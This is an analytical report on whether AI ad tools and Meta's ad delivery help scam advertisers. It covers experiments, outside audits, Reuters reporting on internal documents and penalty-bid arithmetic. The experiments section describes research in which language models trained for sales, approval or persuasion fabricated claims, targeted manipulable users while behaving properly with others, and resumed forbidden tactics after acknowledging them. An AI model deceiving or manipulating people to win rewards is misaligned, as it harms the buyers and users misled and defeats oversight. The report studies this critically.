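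Two of the three texts written for older people reached fewer of them. This is weak evidence that older people, whom scammers often seek out, would be protected from fraud, because the system was delivering a travel article that it already showed mostly to younger users. A fake pension scheme may well draw clicks from older people, and the system would then show it to more of them. In the study by Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, older Facebook users saw more deceptive ads.

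### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou tested whether training a model to sell makes its text less honest. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics sold on Amazon and was told to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description".

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the buyers by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose which product to buy.

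The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model on the pitch that most buyers chose, along with the model's notes for writing it, and discards the other pitch. The second method, text feedback, does the same but also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 buyers thought of the pitches. Unlike a vote on the whole pitch, a buyer's thoughts can show which part of it worked.

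To find dishonest pitches, El and Zou asked the larger model GPT-4o a question about each of 1,024 pitches for products that the sellers had not trained on. They call this a misrepresentation probe. Oddly, the question is whether the text recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, rather than whether it contains a false claim. Even so, humans who labelled 20 of the pitches agreed with the probe on 18.

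One product was a case for a Garmin watch. Before training, the model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material". Silicone is not in the product description. A buyer might not care much, but the model made up this detail despite being instructed to stay true to the description.

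El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the trained model's share of sales against the untrained version, where 50% means no improvement, and the share of pitches that the probe flagged.

| Model and buyers | Training | Sales won | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
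| Qwen, biographies | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, biographies | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, biographies | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, demographics | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, demographics | Text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Llama, demographics | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
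| Llama, demographics | Text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The flagged share rose in all eight rows, which is the best evidence for the paper's claim, but the increases are small. Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57%. That is about five more pitches in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

The headline figure for Llama, a 14% rise in flagged pitches after text feedback, is even weaker because it comes entirely from the first of El and Zou's three probe runs. In that run, the flagged share rose from 1.76% before training to 2.73% after. In the other two, it was 2.54% both before and after. The paper's summary also pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased sales more than text feedback did and raised flagged pitches by only 5.7%.

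The largest sales gains in the table did not come with the largest rises in misrepresentation, as would be expected if selling better made the models less honest. With the biographical buyers, Qwen hardly sold any better after training, yet its misrepresentation had the largest relative rise. Training a model on its own output may make it less accurate regardless of which pitches win. Training a version on randomly chosen pitches would have tested this, but the study compares the trained models only with each other and with the untrained ones.

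Results outside sales were also mixed. In a social media task, Qwen's rate of made-up figures nearly tripled after text feedback, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts received more likes.

El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products to test whether the sales gains carried over to people. Participants preferred the descriptions from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its share with simulated buyers. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty because each participant made about 24 of them.

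The result shows that training on simulated buyers can make text more appealing to real ones, but it provides little evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have been misleading, so nearly all of the gain must have come from honest improvements, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary advertisers.

### Training on approval and persuasion

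*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes earlier experiments with chatbots trained to win simulated users' approval, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

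Ad delivery can also find susceptible people by learning who clicks, but Williams and Carroll's models adapted their writing to each user. AdLlama cannot do this because it writes the text before anyone sees the ad. A sales chatbot that takes over after the click could adapt to each customer, and an investigator posing as an ordinary customer would probably see nothing wrong.

Later studies examined persuasion instead of approval. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among AI agents that bargain over a price, and warns about training such agents to maximise financial gain. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to El and Zou, and reports a much larger effect.

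One experiment turned 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game in which a small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small amount for correct formatting. Any evidence not on the list counted as fabricated, which makes this a much clearer test of fabrication than El and Zou's probe.

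With a juror who started out sceptical, the prosecutor made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It also became far more persuasive. The larger of the two main models raised the juror's belief in guilt by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards.

The fabrication carried over to tasks outside the training, including one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in that task and in one about nutrition advice.

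Wei and colleagues also measured something close to r, the correlation between exaggeration and clicks on which the selection model depends. Across 8,800 games, they compared the juror's final belief with the tactics the prosecutor had used, controlling for the strength of each case. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, so a model could persuade without lying, but the reward did not distinguish between lying and logical argument.

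Many of the fabrications were probably not lies in the ordinary sense. When the researchers asked a model whether its invented claims were true, it often classed them as true, and it became worse at spotting them as training went on. An ad-writing model could come to promise free delivery without internally representing the promise as false. The buyer would lose as much as from a deliberate lie, but a check that looks for signs of intent in the model's reasoning would miss the false promise.

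A prompt that listed the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the models went back to using them as training continued, sometimes right after noting in their reasoning that the tactics were not allowed. El and Zou's instruction to stay true to the description may also have failed because its effect faded during training.

This experiment provides stronger evidence than *Moloch's Bargain*, but its setting is less like advertising. A prosecutor facing a sceptical juror has more reason to invent things than a shop selling a decent television. The same model also played the juror and counted the fabrications, and people may be harder to fool.

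Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business goals raised the rate of deception by two percentage points, which could have been due to chance, while training towards honesty lowered it by two points.

Training length may explain part of the difference. El and Zou trained their models on one round of winning pitches and found a small rise, while Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion over 100 steps and found a large one. This would fit the selection model, in which repeated rounds matter more than a large first batch. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, and nobody seems to have repeated the sales experiment with longer training.

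### Clicks and truth in the same test

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese search company Baidu, comes closest to measuring both ad performance and misleading claims on a real ad platform. The researchers trained an ad-writing model on 400,000 search ads and added the parts of its reward one at a time. They tracked the predicted conversion rate, which is the chance that showing an ad leads to a click and then a conversion. They also tracked a quality score that combines correctness, relevance and the avoidance of risky claims such as exaggeration.

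| What the reward counted | Predicted conversion rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Quality added | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but lowered the quality score by a quarter. When quality was added to the reward, the score recovered, but most of the predicted gain in conversions disappeared. This would be expected if much of that gain had come from text that was wrong, off-topic or overstated.

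The conversions in the table are a model's predictions. An ad-writing model trained on such predictions can learn to exploit their errors, as AdLlama did when its text became repetitive, so some of the gain that disappeared may never have been real. The quality score also combines falsehood with irrelevance, and irrelevance alone does not make an ad fraudulent.

Wang and colleagues ran the finished system, with all the terms in its reward, on live traffic. It brought 9.19% more conversions than Baidu's old model, and 93.98% of its texts passed the company's compliance screening, up from 73%. A platform that starts from a poor model can evidently improve conversions and compliance together. *R^3* (2026), which describes a model that rewrites ads to meet a platform's rules, likewise reports a three-day live test in which compliance rose and advertisers accepted more of the rewrites. An ad that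 passes screening can still be false, because a screening system can catch a banned phrase but usually can't tell whether a shop advertising televisions has any.

No trial has given some advertisers a click-trained model and others one not trained on clicks, then recorded both clicks and false claims. Meta's AdLlama test did this for clicks only. It produced about 640,000 ad variations, and raters could compare a sample of them with the advertisers' original texts and product pages. If the actual share of variations with false claims had risen from 2% to 3%, about 3,800 variations from each group would probably be enough to detect the increase. The same raters could label some of the 7 million training pairs to estimate r for real ads.

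That would settle whether click training makes ordinary advertisers less truthful, but not whether it helps scammers more than honest sellers. Nobody can ethically test that by running fake investment ads. Meta could instead identify the advertisers in its trial whom it later banned for fraud, and check whether AdLlama raised their click rates more than other advertisers'.

The 2024 trial was probably too small to measure how much fraudulent advertisers gained. If 1% of its advertisers were fraudulent, the margin of error on their gain would be around 60%, far too wide to compare with an average gain of 6.7%. With the same share of fraudsters, a trial across all of the roughly 9 million small businesses that use Meta's AI creative tools would reduce the margin to about 4%.

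## Test purchases and outside audits of scam ads

Only Meta can check whether its ad-writing tools helped the advertisers it later banned. Outsiders can place their own ads and see what the software suggests, or collect ads that other people receive.

### A reporter buys scam ads

In an article republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters describes testing Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes with ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram for a week in November 2025. The ads asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. To place them, Horwitz set up a flimsy website for "Jeff Horwitz Research", rented ad accounts through agencies and told the agencies that he wanted to run banned ads.

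To stay within the law, Horwitz limited his wording to the question about returns. Meta's Advantage+ software then proposed 10 variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One variant began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", which turned Horwitz's question into a claim that the scheme works. Meta's model made similar additions to the LED television ad in the company's own guide. A real shop might offer an "unbeatable price", but no investment reliably pays 10% a week.

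Meta suggested that Horwitz authorize all the variants, so that its software could test them and direct his money to the best performers. Some of the claims broke Reuters' rule against false statements, so he declined and ran his own version. The first ads passed Meta's review within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and brought in more than three dozen inquiries, one of them from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz replied to everyone that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

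If he spent the planned $300, each inquiry cost him at most about $8. At that price, a scammer who persuaded one inquirer in fifty to invest would pay about $400 per victim, far less than many victims of investment fraud lose.

The test shows what Meta's tool will write for an obviously dubious offer, but not how such variants perform or how often scammers use them. Even if Horwitz had authorized the variants, the test would have been too small to compare their performance reliably. If Meta had divided the 20,000 users evenly among eleven texts, each text would have reached about 1,800 people and drawn perhaps nine clicks at the click rate of Horwitz's own ads. Chance alone could easily give one text five clicks and another fourteen.

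The test is also weak evidence about ad delivery, because Horwitz did not run a legitimate ad for comparison. His ads might not have lasted a week on an ordinary account, since Meta gives some agency accounts extra protection against automatic removal.

### Who receives deceptive ads

The most careful public study of who sees such ads predates Meta's text generator. Ali and colleagues recruited their panel through Facebook and the survey site Prolific. A browser extension recorded the ads in each person's news feed between November 2021 and September 2022. Of the 184 people who enrolled, the researchers kept the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads.

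The extension captured 88,509 different ads. Every month the researchers randomly selected up to 200 per participant and classified them by hand. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, an annotator visited the page it led to, looked at the advertiser's Facebook page and read customer reviews. Annotators also classified a shared 5% of each month's ads to measure agreement. Their final score was 0.726, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is respectable for judgements this difficult.

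The largest group of "problematic" ads dealt with sensitive subjects such as loans, alcohol and weight loss, and some of those ads were for ordinary savings accounts. Deceptive ads, the category closest to scams, made up 1.8% of the classified ads. That share is a better guide to fraud than the 10% median for all problematic ads.

Of the panel's 132 participants, 36 accounted for 80% of the times a deceptive ad appeared, while the same share of neutral ads was spread over 60 participants. Either software that finds susceptible people or scammers who choose their audience carefully would produce this pattern.

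Participants disliked 49% of the deceptive ads they rated, compared with 29% of the neutral ones. They did not dislike the other 51% of the deceptive ads, which limits how much users' complaints can lower a scam ad's quality score.

Ali and colleagues used Facebook's explanations of why a user is seeing an ad to separate the advertisers' choices from Facebook's. About 21% of the ads had the default audience of all US adults, some 267 million people. The advertisers of those ads had not targeted a particular group, so the researchers attributed any remaining difference between groups to the platform. The table shows how much larger or smaller each group's share of such ads was, in percentage points, after adjusting for the other characteristics measured.

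| Group and type of ad | All ads | Default audience only |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980, problematic | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Born before 1980, deceptive | +1.1 | +1.1 (could be chance) |
| Women, problematic | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive | +0.5 (could be chance) | +2.8 |
| Black participants, clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (could be chance) |

The evidence that the platform contributes to older people seeing more problematic ads in general looks solid, but it is weaker for deceptive ads alone. The estimate for older participants is the same in both columns, which fits the view that delivery causes the skew, but with fewer ads the researchers could not rule out chance. The estimate for clickbait shown to Black participants barely changed but became less certain, so Ali and colleagues' conclusion that these participants saw more clickbait only because advertisers targeted them seems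 too strong. The result for Hispanic participants is based on 16 people.

Advertisers can still influence who sees an ad when they keep the default audience. An ad's wording can change who sees it, as El Fraihi and colleagues later found with travel ads. Budgets may matter too, but Ali and colleagues had no data on them. Honest advertisers may also bid more for some groups, which would leave more ad space for scams shown to everyone else. Scammers who set an age range included older people more often than neutral advertisers did, so the scammers and the platform probably both contributed.

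*Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, Smothers and colleagues, 2022) compared ads on YouTube videos about conspiracy theories with ads on a control set of videos drawn from YouTube's homepage and recommendations. From June to October 2021, automated browsers in Iowa and Oregon visited the videos and recorded 184,218 ad impressions (single showings of an ad). Deceptive or predatory ads made up 15% of impressions on the conspiracy videos and 1.4% on the controls. Most of the difference came from ads for courses that promised an easy income from online business.

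The gap in how many deceptive ads a viewer would encounter was much smaller, because ads appeared on conspiracy videos only 16% as often as on the controls. YouTube had probably barred many of the videos from carrying advertising. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.7 times as many deceptive ads per visit. If reputable ads disappear from a page, scams make up a larger share of what remains, even if no scammer has targeted the page.

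Ballard and colleagues had switched off ad personalization, so the viewer's browsing history should not explain the difference. The researchers say they cannot tell whether advertisers chose these videos or Google's software predicted that such ads would do well there.

### Millions of scam ads with few views each

European rules now require platforms to publish data on the ads they run, so auditors can count millions of ads. For *The Scam Ad Machine* (2026), Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues collected 14.57 million Meta ads over 23 days. Each ad had some English text and had reached users in the regions Meta's ad library covers, chiefly the EU and the UK. The researchers classed an ad as a scam if it led to a website or other infrastructure associated with fake shops, phishing, malware or similar threats.

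By that definition, 31% of the ads were scams. The authors work for Gen, which sells security software and so benefits when people worry about online threats. They give no error rate for their classification, and misclassifying one web address could mislabel thousands of ads that lead to it.

Scam ads received 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions in the same data, or 2.8%. This is very different from their share of ads because scam ads and other ads averaged different numbers of impressions per ad.

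| Ads | Number | Impressions | Impressions per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads from the ten largest scam advertisers | 2.53 million | 58 million | 23 |
| Other scam ads | 1.98 million | 246 million | 124 |
| All other ads | 10.06 million | 10,456 million | 1,039 |

The average scam ad got about a fifteenth as many views as the average ordinary ad. This counts against the simplest version of the amplification claim, that the delivery system routinely gives scams more reach than honest ads. Scam ads may have averaged fewer views because Meta removed many of them early, because their buyers spent very little on each, or because they lost most of their auctions. With millions of scam ads in the average, a few could also have spread widely without raising it much. Together, the scam ads still got 304 million impressions in 23 days, or about 13 million a day.

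Scammers probably make huge numbers of copies of an ad to survive removals, rather than to find the most persuasive version. Corrons and colleagues saw Meta take down one ad while others with the same message and web address kept running. At a click rate of 1%, an ad with 23 views gets a click only about a fifth of the time, so the software can learn almost nothing from it alone. It could learn more by pooling data from similar ads, and the researchers did find near-identical text across many campaigns.

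An American audit found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* examined the biggest spenders on political ads in Meta's ad library in mid-2025. The library keeps political ads for seven years but drops other US ads once they stop running. The project counted an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering government benefits that fact-checkers had identified as fake or drawing many complaints from people who said it had cheated them.

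It identified 63 such advertisers, which together had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million. One, called Senior Health Daily USA, ran 59 identical copies of a video about a fictitious spending card. Meta removed more than three quarters of the copies, and the advertiser posted a new batch the next month. Because the project began with the top spenders, its count can't be used to estimate how common scams are among political ads as a whole. The project does show that some scam advertisers have large budgets, although the average of 23 views per ad in the European data might suggest otherwise.

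Advertisers had set many of the project's example ads to target people over 65. The Alliance for Retired Americans (2026) reports a similar result from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts drew an estimated 215 million views in a year, nearly three quarters of them from users aged 65 and over. The ads were about Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, so honest ads on the subject would presumably draw an older audience too. These figures show who is at risk, but not how much of the skew comes from Meta's predictions.

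Ads for dubious health products seem to reach more people than the average scam ad in the Gen data. An investigation published by the Social Science Research Council collected 350,549 such Facebook ads from 2023 to 2026. Their combined reach in the EU was almost 878 million, or about 2,500 per ad, counting each person once for every ad they saw. Health authorities had flagged about a fifth of the products as illegal or dangerous. Some of the difference in reach may be because these figures cover each ad's full run, while the Gen data cover only 23 days.

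The problem extends beyond social media. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied ads on 450 news websites around the world, looking for advertorials, which are sales pages written to resemble news articles. They counted a page as problematic only if it had the structure of an advertorial and security and reputation services gave reason to distrust its domain.

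Over five months, researchers collected 186,000 ad links and found more than 10,000 instances of problematic advertorials on 193 of the sites. They found 2.5 times as many different advertorial domains when visiting from a US location as when visiting from the EU. The count required two separate signs of trouble, so it is more cautious than one based on web addresses alone, though a misleading page is not always an outright fraud.

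### How many impersonation ads are made with AI

There is plenty of evidence that scammers use AI to impersonate people, but nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how often.

The Tech Transparency Project found deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Bernie Sanders and others promoting nonexistent government payments. One used footage of a Trump speech to make him appear to promise $5,000 to every American, though he had said nothing like that in the speech. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes ads for fake concealed-carry permits that reached millions of people on Meta's platforms. The ads often used AI-generated material to deceive seniors and veterans.

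*Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, by academic researchers Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, identified more than 40 Facebook pages with AI-generated ads during Canada's 2025 election campaign. The ads posed as news from outlets such as CBC and promoted fraudulent investments. Meta blocks news in Canada, so users had no real CBC posts to compare with the fakes. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, also by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, put the count at 83 pages a week later. The network may have doubled, or the researchers may have become better at finding it. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, and none said they were in Canada.

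One example in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) is a false story that Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial expert, had been arrested for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency platform. A study that starts from AI-generated content can describe how a scam works but can't measure what share of scams use AI.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to protect users from scam ads. The Commission said millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Abdullahi's *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that the findings also call for better advertiser verification and that Meta firmly rejects them.

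The Commission's total is plausible. Corrons and colleagues counted 144 million impressions of scam ads in the EU in 23 days. At that rate, ads with English text alone would get about 2.3 billion impressions a year. But the Commission mentions AI-made impersonation of public figures only as an example.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites the FBI's report for 2025, in which about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Going by the other figures in the paper, that is around 6% of all investment fraud complaints and 7% of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims can report AI only if they notice it, and good fakes are hard to notice. These figures also include scams that reached people through messages or dating sites, so they don't measure scam ads alone.

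Counting AI labels on ads would be even less reliable. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection software. The software flagged AI-made material in one in eleven Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. If the detector is roughly right, AI-made pictures and voices are already common in ordinary advertising, so finding them in a scam ad is not evidence that scammers rely on AI more than other advertisers do.

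Researchers could compare the AI-made share of scam ads with that of ordinary ads by running the same detector on random samples of each. The 4.5 million scam ads that Corrons and colleagues identified would be a good source for the scam sample. With 1,000 ads in each sample, the estimated shares would be accurate to within about three percentage points, not counting the detector's errors.

Even a precise share would be weak evidence about Meta's ad-writing tools. A fake video of a president was almost certainly made elsewhere and uploaded as a finished ad. In such cases, any amplification by the platform has to come from selection or delivery rather than generation.

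### What outsiders can measure

Audits of discrimination in housing ads offer a better method for studying delivery. Under a legal settlement, Meta must limit how far the audience for a housing ad differs from the group the advertiser made eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that the official reviewer, whom Meta proposes and pays, works from summary data that Meta supplies every four months. The reviewer places no ads and so can do little to check those data. The researchers recommend adding test ads, which an outsider can buy without access to Meta's records.

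The same approach could work for scams. An auditor would buy two ads with the same budget, objective and default audience, one worded like an investment scam and the other like an ordinary savings offer. Both would lead to a page that explains the test and warns about fraud. If the scam-like ad reached many more people over 65, the advertiser's settings could not explain the difference. Such a test would briefly expose people to a misleading offer, as Horwitz's test did, and Meta might well close the account.

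| Design | Generation | Selection | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test purchase | Shows what the tool writes for one offer | Can compare variants if the buyer authorizes them and reaches enough people | Gives reach, with nothing to compare it to |
| Panel of users | Shows finished ads, rarely who or what wrote them | Misses variants that the software dropped | Shows who received which ads, and partly separates the platform's role |
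| Automated visits to sites or videos | Shows finished ads and the pages they lead to | Misses variants that the software dropped | Shows where ads appear, but not which people see them |
| Count from an ad library | Can reveal deepfakes and copied text | Shows how many copies ran, but not how they performed | Gives total views and sometimes ages, without a cause |
| Matched pair of test ads | Uses text that the auditor supplies | Can compare two texts, though delivery may send them to different people | Isolates the effect of the ad's content on who sees it |

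Selection, the step in which Meta's software favours some versions of an ad over others, is the hardest to observe from outside. A test purchase could in principle measure it, but Horwitz had good reason not to try, and an auditor who did would have to show false promises to tens of thousands of people. Scammers who authorize every variant already generate the data such a test would produce each day, and Meta records which versions its software favoured and how much money went to each.

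## What Meta's internal documents show

In November and December 2025, Reuters published three investigations, since republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. In these documents, Meta staff estimated how many scam ads users saw and how much money the ads made, and set out rules for stopping an advertiser. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". In the replies that Reuters published, he did not claim that any of the documents were fake.

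The documents are useful mainly for understanding how Meta delivers ads and how it enforces its rules against scams. Enforcement determines how many scam ads there are to deliver. Reuters reported nothing from the documents about whether scammers use Meta's ad-writing tools, or whether Meta's software favours the scammers' ad variants.

### Estimates of scale

Lawsuits and news stories often quote these estimates together, although they measure different things.

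| Estimate | What it measures | Date of document | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% of revenue, about $16 billion | Projected 2024 revenue from scams, illegal gambling and other banned products together | Late 2024 | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; the true figure is lower |
| 15 billion a day | Showings of "higher risk" scam ads, which have clear signs of fraud | December 2024 | Only the general reply that the documents are selective |
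| About $7 billion a year | Revenue from the higher-risk scam ads | Late 2024 | Only the general reply |
| One third | Successful US scams that involved Meta's platforms, through ads or otherwise | May 2025 | Only the general reply |

The $16 billion is the broadest of the revenue figures. It includes revenue from ads for unlicensed online casinos, even those that pay their winners. The $7 billion covers only ads with clear signs of fraud and is presumably part of the $16 billion. If both estimates are right, scam ads brought in between 4% and 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The reporting doesn't show how much of the remaining $9 billion came from subtler scams, casinos or banned pills.

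The 15 billion figure counts showings, so one ad that a million people see counts a million times. Roughly 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps each day, which works out to about four higher-risk scam ads per person a day. Meta doesn't publish its total number of ad showings, so outsiders can't calculate what share of all ads the 15 billion represents. Dividing the $7 billion by a year of showings gives about $1.30 per thousand. A price that low suggests that many of the ads ran in markets where advertising is cheap, or that the two estimates cover somewhat different sets of ads.

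Stone said the 10.1% included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to provide. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta put fraud at less than 10% of revenue, again without an alternative figure. Meta's claim hardly contradicts the document, because the 10.1% also covers gambling and banned goods.

Meta's estimates may also miss some scams. In late 2024, Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If staff counted only ads that broke the written rules, the estimates leave out scams like these. The 10.1% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of everything a user would call a scam or a banned product.

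Meta's $7 billion is 4.3% of its 2024 revenue, and scam ads received a similar share of views, 2.8%, in the European data that Corrons and colleagues collected. Views and revenue are different measures, and the definitions of a scam differ, but the rough agreement with an outside figure makes an estimate of a few percent more believable.

### What happens after a click

Meta's documents also record that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the personalization system tries to match ads to each user's interests. This is the most direct inside evidence on how scam ads are delivered, since Meta can observe what users click and what they see next. It matches the learning loop expected in theory.

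Reuters gives no figure for the effect and doesn't explain how Meta's staff established it. They may have inferred it from how the system works, or compared people who clicked with people who didn't. A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, because people who click on fake investment ads probably resemble the people investment scammers already reach.

The description in the documents would fit either a small or a large effect from a click. If a user normally sees four higher-risk scam ads a day, a 10% increase for a week would add about three ads, while a doubling for three months would add about 360. Meta could measure the effect by ignoring clicks on ads it later banned when it makes predictions for a random group of users.

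Santa Clara County, California's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argues that Meta steers fraud towards the people most likely to believe it. The county's lawyers relied on public documents, including the Reuters reports, so the complaint adds no new measurement. It quotes Meta's statement that GEM, its newer ad-ranking model, learns "from a much longer history" of what each user has done. One click on a scam could therefore affect a person's ads for longer than it once did. The longer history would also include any similar ads the person hid or reported, which might reduce the effect.

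In other internal tests, Meta staff found that after Taiwan began requiring identity checks, the company's system showed ads from advertisers blocked there more often in other countries.

### The 95% threshold and the strike limits

The 95% certainty that Meta's software needs before it bans an advertiser implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, H the harm from letting a scammer continue and L the loss from banning an honest business. Banning does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, so the best threshold is:

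**p = L / (L + H)**

Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers makes sense only if one wrongful ban is as bad as letting 19 scammers carry on. If the software rates 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be scammers and its ratings are accurate, about 800 of them are scammers, and all 1,000 can keep advertising.

That ratio is hard to defend once H includes victims' losses. A shop can usually appeal a ban, but people who send money to a fake investment club seldom get it back. However, the formula only compares a ban with doing nothing, while Meta also charges many suspects more and has other grounds for removing them.

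The Santa Clara complaint alleges that Meta can raise the threshold to meet revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has not yet proved it. The Reuters reports do not show Meta doing this.

Meta also counts strikes, which are recorded violations. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Reuters doesn't explain how the strike limits relate to the 95% threshold.

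The proportion of an advertiser's ads that break the rules is better evidence of dishonesty than its number of strikes. If software wrongly flags 1% of honest ads, an honest advertiser with 50,000 ads will collect 500 strikes. In one case, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging Beijing Tengze more. It later cut ties with the company, but didn't tell Reuters when.

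### How penalty bids work

A penalty bid makes a suspected fraudster pay more to win an ad auction. Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024, and staff described them that summer as a centrepiece of the company's work against scams. Reuters doesn't report the formula or the size of the penalty.

In the earlier auction, a scammer bids $1.50 a click with a click rate of 1.5%, while an honest advertiser, here a shop, bids $1.00 with a click rate of 1%. Meta applies the penalty by counting only part of the scammer's bid. The table shows the result for 1,000 views, assuming that the two ads are of equal quality and that the winner pays just enough to beat the other advertiser.

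| Share of scammer's bid that counts | Scammer's score | Shop's score | Winner | Winner's price per click | Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $22.50 | $10 | Scammer | $0.67 | $10 |
| 50% | $11.25 | $10 | Scammer | $1.33 | $20 |
| 40% | $9.00 | $10 | Shop | $0.90 | $9 |

If half the scammer's bid counts, the scam ad still runs and Meta earns twice as much from it. If only 40% counts, the shop wins and Meta earns a dollar less. Both outcomes would occur across billions of auctions, which fits Reuters' report that Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from those it did sell.

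Stone said that tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall, but he gave no figures. The fall in revenue suggests that the penalties drove out many scam ads as well as raising their price. This counts against the accusation that Meta designed the penalties mainly to make money.

Personalized delivery weakens the penalty, however. In the earlier example, 3% of the susceptible tenth of users click the scam ad, so it scores $45 with them. If Meta counts only 40% of the bid, the scam still scores $18 and beats the honest ad's $10. Meta would have to count less than about 22% to keep the scam away from these people. A uniform percentage penalty therefore removes scams first from the screens of people who would have ignored or reported them, so reports could fall a good deal while victims' losses hardly change.

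Santa Clara County objects that Meta has already identified these advertisers as likely scammers and only has to reject them. Whether that is right depends on how likely they are to be scammers. Among advertisers with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, a ban would hit seven honest businesses for every three scammers, so a surcharge seems reasonable. At 90%, it is hard to see why Meta should sell them ads at all. The reporting doesn't show at what probability the surcharge begins.

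The county also bases an argument on the auction's quality score. It says that if Meta gives a scam ad a low score, Meta knows the ad is a scam and runs it anyway, and that if Meta gives it a high score, Meta rewards the scam. But the score doesn't measure honesty directly, so Meta can give a high score to a polished scam it hasn't recognised and a low score to a clumsy ad for a real shop.

### Limits on lost revenue

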